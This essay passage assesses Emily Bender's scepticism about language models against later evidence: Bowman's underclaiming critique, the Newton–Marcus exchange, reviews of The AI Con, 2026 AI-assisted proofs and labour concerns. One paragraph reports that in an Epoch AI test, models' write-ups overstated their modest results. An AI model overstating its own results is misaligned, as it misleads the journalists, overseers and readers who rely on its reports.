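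Even he has stopped using the parrot for AI agents, and in *on flocks* he proposes "stochastic flocks" instead. Programming agents are a particularly awkward case for the 2020 argument because they can write a Java program, run it and receive the output or an error message. The output is still text, but Bender and Koller left this kind of text out of the training data when they asked their imaginary model to run Java.

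## Did the sceptical stance underestimate progress?

People who say that skeptics underestimated AI are often talking about someone other than Bender. Samuel Bowman made the most careful version of this criticism before she wrote her essay, and he addressed it to other researchers in language technology. The blogger Scott Alexander in 2022 and the journalist Casey Newton in 2024 were mostly writing about Gary Marcus, one of the critics in Johnson's article. Only some of what these three wrote also applies to Bender. Reviewers of *The AI Con*, a book that she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published in May 2025, did criticize her by name.

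### Bowman's evidence of underclaiming

Bowman thought that researchers had become so wary of hype that they were making false claims that understated progress. His first example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who tested programs that answer questions about a passage. They used a simple algorithm to alter a reading test in ways that made many of the best programs of the time answer wrongly but did not fool people. The strongest program in their study scored 81 out of 100 on the original test, 39 on one altered version and 50 on another.

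By 2019, a newer program scored 69 and 77 out of 100 on the same altered tests. The older one had scored 39 and 50, so the errors had roughly halved. But researchers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described the latest systems. An award-winning paper from 2020 used it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

The old result was clearly out of date, but the weakness remained. The 2019 program scored 89 on the original test, so the first set of alterations still lowered its score by 20 points. In 2020, an accurate writer would have said that programs were still fairly easy to fool, though much less so than before.

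Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed language models. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in fall 2018. Someone reading that literature would compare the successes of current models with the failures of old ones. For example, on a test of common sense with sentences much like Melanie Mitchell's about the sports car and the mail truck, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer model DeBERTa got 96% right.

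Ten papers is a small sample, and Bowman found a shorter lag, about two years, at another conference later in 2021. But some lag is unavoidable, since careful analysis and peer review take time. This complicates Bender's call for peer-reviewed evidence for capability claims, because developers have often replaced a model by the time reviewers approve a study of it.

One of Bowman's criticisms is about the parrots paper, which Bender co-wrote. Some researchers make a test harder by keeping only questions that a program gets wrong. If they do this thoroughly, the program scores zero, however many other questions it can answer. The parrots paper cited results from a milder version, in which weak programs filter the questions, as evidence that "no actual language understanding is taking place". Bowman called the paper's description of this procedure misleading because the filtering can lower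 scores by an arbitrary amount, and he seems to be right. Bender asks companies how they chose the examples they publish, and the same question applies to the examples in these tests.

Bowman gave two reasons why underclaiming matters. The first is that it can damage researchers' credibility. Suppose a company finds that a language model screens résumés well enough for its purposes. If a researcher tells the managers that the model doesn't understand language, they may conclude that she is out of touch and be less likely to listen when she says it discriminates against women, even if she can prove it. This is plausible, but Bowman gave no example of a company that ignored a warning for this reason, and companies have many other motives for ignoring warnings.

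His second reason is stronger. He expected better language technology to cause upheavals in medicine, law and education and to make mass surveillance more effective. He also took seriously the possibility that much more capable systems would be catastrophic. A government that underestimates today's systems will probably also underestimate how soon it needs to prepare for the next ones.

Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is well behind the best available, and whether someone designed the test to make it fail. He based this on the "Bender Rule", Bender's advice that researchers should name the human language they study. He deliberately left successes out of the rule because developers usually make sure that a new model can do what the old one did, whereas a new model may not repeat the old one's failures.

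### Alexander, Newton and Marcus

Alexander described the disappearing failures as a cycle. Someone releases an AI system that does amazing things. A critic, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at some trivial task and argues that the task requires true intelligence, which a pattern-matcher lacks. Within a few months or years, someone builds a bigger pattern-matcher that does the task easily. The critics then make the same argument about a slightly harder task.

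Newton quoted this account in December 2024, in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, and thought the cycle was still going. Marcus had pointed out that GPT-2 was terrible at arithmetic and GPT-3 proposed absurd solutions to everyday problems. By 2023, GPT-4 got all of Marcus's prompts right.

Marcus replied to Newton by email that the newer models often receive "THE EXACT EXAMPLES" that critics have published, but still miss slight variations. This is a good objection, essentially Bender's question about training data, and anyone can test it by writing new variations. Marcus also doubted that growth would continue, since babies double in size "until they don't". This is true, but it doesn't help predict when growth will stop.

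Newton divided critics of AI into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those, including himself, who think it is real and dangerous. To show that it is real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and a list of uses. The users and the money are evidence of demand more than of ability. The list is more helpful, but it includes software that detects tuberculosis from a patient's voice, and Newton had said that by "AI" he meant generative AI and language models. That software may well be a different technology, in which case he made the mistake Bender warns about when she says the term "AI" lumps unrelated things together.

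A better everyday example comes from a column in The Argument that opposes the phrase "stochastic parrot" and mainly criticises the Atlantic writer Tyler Austin Harper. The columnist wanted an old, purely text-predicting model for comparison, so she asked Anthropic's Claude to install one on her computer. Claude had GPT-2 running within five minutes. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. This is only one person's experience, but she could judge the result by whether the program ran rather than by how intelligent Claude's text sounded.

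The reaction to Newton was mostly about his two camps. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the essay one of Newton's most poorly considered, though he admitted that some of it was "dead-on". In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he cited a taxonomy by the education writer Benjamin Riley.

Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, sorted AI skeptics into at least nine groups, including cognitive scientists, artists, teachers and people who enjoy finding software's weird output. He thought only one group, commentators such as Ed Zitron, came close to saying that AI is fake. When he pressed Newton for skeptics other than Marcus, Newton could name only people from that group. Riley put Bender in "the DAIR wing", named after the research institute Timnit Gebru founded. According to Riley, its members "absolutely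 do not believe that AI is fake" and regard it as the latest of many technologies that people have used for oppression.

Some people on the list objected to being there. In a 2024 post about the taxonomy, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that Riley had described his group correctly. But Bender and Margaret Mitchell protested vehemently in February 2026 when Riley's *In defense of stochastic parrots* (2026) called them AI skeptics. Riley understood the objection, since the word also brings vaccine skeptics to mind, but he kept the word because he didn't have a better one.

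### The reviews of *The AI Con*

The most thoughtful critical review is *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (2025), by the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju in The India Forum. He agrees with Bender and Hanna on much, including the biased algorithms that some American states use to advise judges on bail and the hidden labor of people who flag toxic output. But he thinks they trivialize real scientific progress. Their discussion of AI in science covers its misuse but omits the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, awarded partly for advances in predicting how proteins fold.

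Bender could answer that a success with proteins is not evidence about chatbots. In her January 2026 article on the term AI, she lists protein-structure software among the unrelated technologies that share the label. However, Raju points out that the protein researchers drew on algorithms that others had developed for processing language, so the two technologies are probably more closely related than her list suggests.

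Raju also gives an example from board games. A chess game can be written as a list of starting and ending squares, such as d2d4 for a pawn's first move. A model trained only on such lists has no word for "pawn", but if it reliably plays legal moves in new positions, it must have learned something about chess. Researchers tested this on a small scale with chess, and then in more detail with Othello. When they looked inside the Othello model, they found that it had developed a representation of the game.

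This is better evidence than Raju's argument about memorization. He calculates that a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word-pieces allows 10³⁰ different sequences of six, far more than the number of sentences people have ever written, so a model can't have memorized a reply to each. But nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that nobody would type, and like Johnson's Google search, the calculation only rules out copying.

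A blog review, *"The AI Con" Con*, is much more hostile. The reviewer thinks the book's description of AI would have been accurate enough in 2020, but that Bender and Hanna have not updated it. For example, they call ChatGPT "souped-up autocomplete" and ignore what models learn from later stages of training. They also describe harms without comparing them with benefits. A chatbot's bad advice to a patient matters, but so do its good advice and what the patient would have done without the chatbot.

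The reviewer adds that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology they discuss. They can still be right about data centers and working conditions, but to judge capabilities they must rely on other people's reports of inputs and outputs, which Bender has argued for years are unreliable.

Some of the blogger's objections fail. For example, he asks how AI could replace writers if it produces only useless slop. A publisher that doesn't care much about readers might still replace its writers if the slop is cheap enough.

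The reviews also make Riley's description of Bender look too generous. In a passage the blogger quotes, Bender and Hanna write that today's AI neither works for nor helps most of the world's population. They may not think AI is fake, but they make strong negative claims about what it can do. Those claims need evidence too, and some look less accurate now than when they were made.

### Mathematics after Q*

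In 2023, Bender compared Q*'s reported success on grade-school maths problems to what a pocket calculator can do. Mathematics is a good test of her stance because people can check a proof without relying on how clever it sounds. Less than three years later, AI models were producing important new mathematics.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or squeezes space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo the first. A single rule that meets this condition but sends two different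 points to the same place refutes the conjecture, because the starting point can't be recovered from the result.

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. A patient person could do much of the checking with a pocket calculator. Tao also noted that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

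In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The Quantum Insider (2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Roughly, the theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson (2026), who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The proof also has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

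These results are very hard to reconcile with Bender's more dismissive statements, such as her remark that correct output is "just by chance". Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step, so the result doesn't depend on a human reader supplying a meaning that isn't there. Random text would essentially never contain a valid proof of a hard theorem, so chance is a poor explanation even if the system made many failed attempts first. Marcus's objection about published examples doesn't apply either, since nobody had a proof to put in the training data.

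Her judgment of the Q* report holds up better. She said, correctly, that an anonymous account of an unreleased system was poor evidence for a breakthrough. She didn't predict in that thread that language models would never prove theorems. Her mistake was to treat how easy the problems were as a reason to dismiss the result. If a general method had begun to solve word problems, the important question was how quickly it would improve, and comparing it with a calculator couldn't show that.

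The same scrutiny was still useful in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. That is less than half a percent of the total, but one day is only long enough to find the most obvious mistakes. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. For the rest, mathematicians have to do more of the checking themselves.

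According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is an extraordinary result, but a reader who knew only that the model had made progress on 372 problems might badly overestimate its chance of solving any particular one.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found a clearer case of overstatement. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results, so a journalist who relied on them would have misinformed readers. Two newer models did better, but their training data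 included information about the human method, so Bender's question about training data is essential for interpreting their scores.

Claude Fable 5 comes from the same family as the model that produced the Jacobian counterexample. Evidently, a major success in one kind of research does not guarantee even modest success in another.

### Harm, labor and power

Some of Bender's allies would say that capability is the wrong thing to argue about. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) criticize both people who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss language models and people who soften their criticism whenever the models improve. They think the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost", and are especially concerned that AI unequally displaces work that women have traditionally done.

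Riley makes a similar argument. He tells his fellow skeptics that they are wrong if they say language models can never produce anything useful, since many millions of people evidently find them useful. But he argues that a useful thing can still be harmful. He once stood in line behind a man who was buying an enormous handgun because six rattlesnakes had entered his house. The gun was useful to that man, but Riley would still abolish firearms. He thinks chatbots harm students precisely because they are good at sparing them the effort that learning requires.

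This position is coherent, and no theorem refutes it. A proof about quantum computers doesn't show that a town should accept a data center, or that a company may train a model on a novelist's work without paying her. But it is Riley's position more than Bender's, because Bender has also made claims about what the models can't do. The harms also often depend on what the models can do, particularly the harms to jobs.

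Bender and Hanna write in *The AI Con* that AI will not replace your job but will make it "a lot shittier". Raju, in The India Forum, thinks they underestimate the danger because they dismiss the technology. He expects software that writes code to threaten programmers in cities like Bengaluru, and compares these programmers with the mill workers of Mumbai and Ahmedabad, who suddenly became poor when the textile mills closed about 40 years ago. This is a concrete case of Bowman's worry about preparedness. A union that expects jobs to get worse will bargain over surveillance and workload, but if it expects them to disappear, it will probably care more about severance pay and retraining.

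On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic made its stock market debut, Bender talked about displaced workers herself. In *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), a report by the Seattle television station KIRO 7, she said that regulators should pay attention to "the real harms" to the environment, labor, education and healthcare. She worried that the new money could buy influence over officials and draw their attention to hypothetical future dangers. She wanted policy debates to center on the people affected, such as those who live near data centers and those who lose work "because their boss says a machine can do their job".

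Her wording leaves open whether the boss is right that the machine can do the job, but the best response depends on the answer. Exposing the hype may persuade the company to hire people again if the machine can't do the job, but if it can, the workers will need another kind of help.

She is more combative on *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, the podcast she hosts with Hanna. The notes for *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, an episode published on 24 November 2026, accuse top Democrats of deepening their ties with the technology industry and "AI safety" grifters. "Grifters" is an accusation of bad faith, and Bender would surely want evidence for a comparable accusation against her. It also doesn't explain where the arguments about catastrophic risk go wrong, which critics would have to do to correct them. Bowman considered those arguments inconclusive, but thought it would be valuable to correct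 them if they were mistaken, since people were already directing large amounts of money and research because of them.
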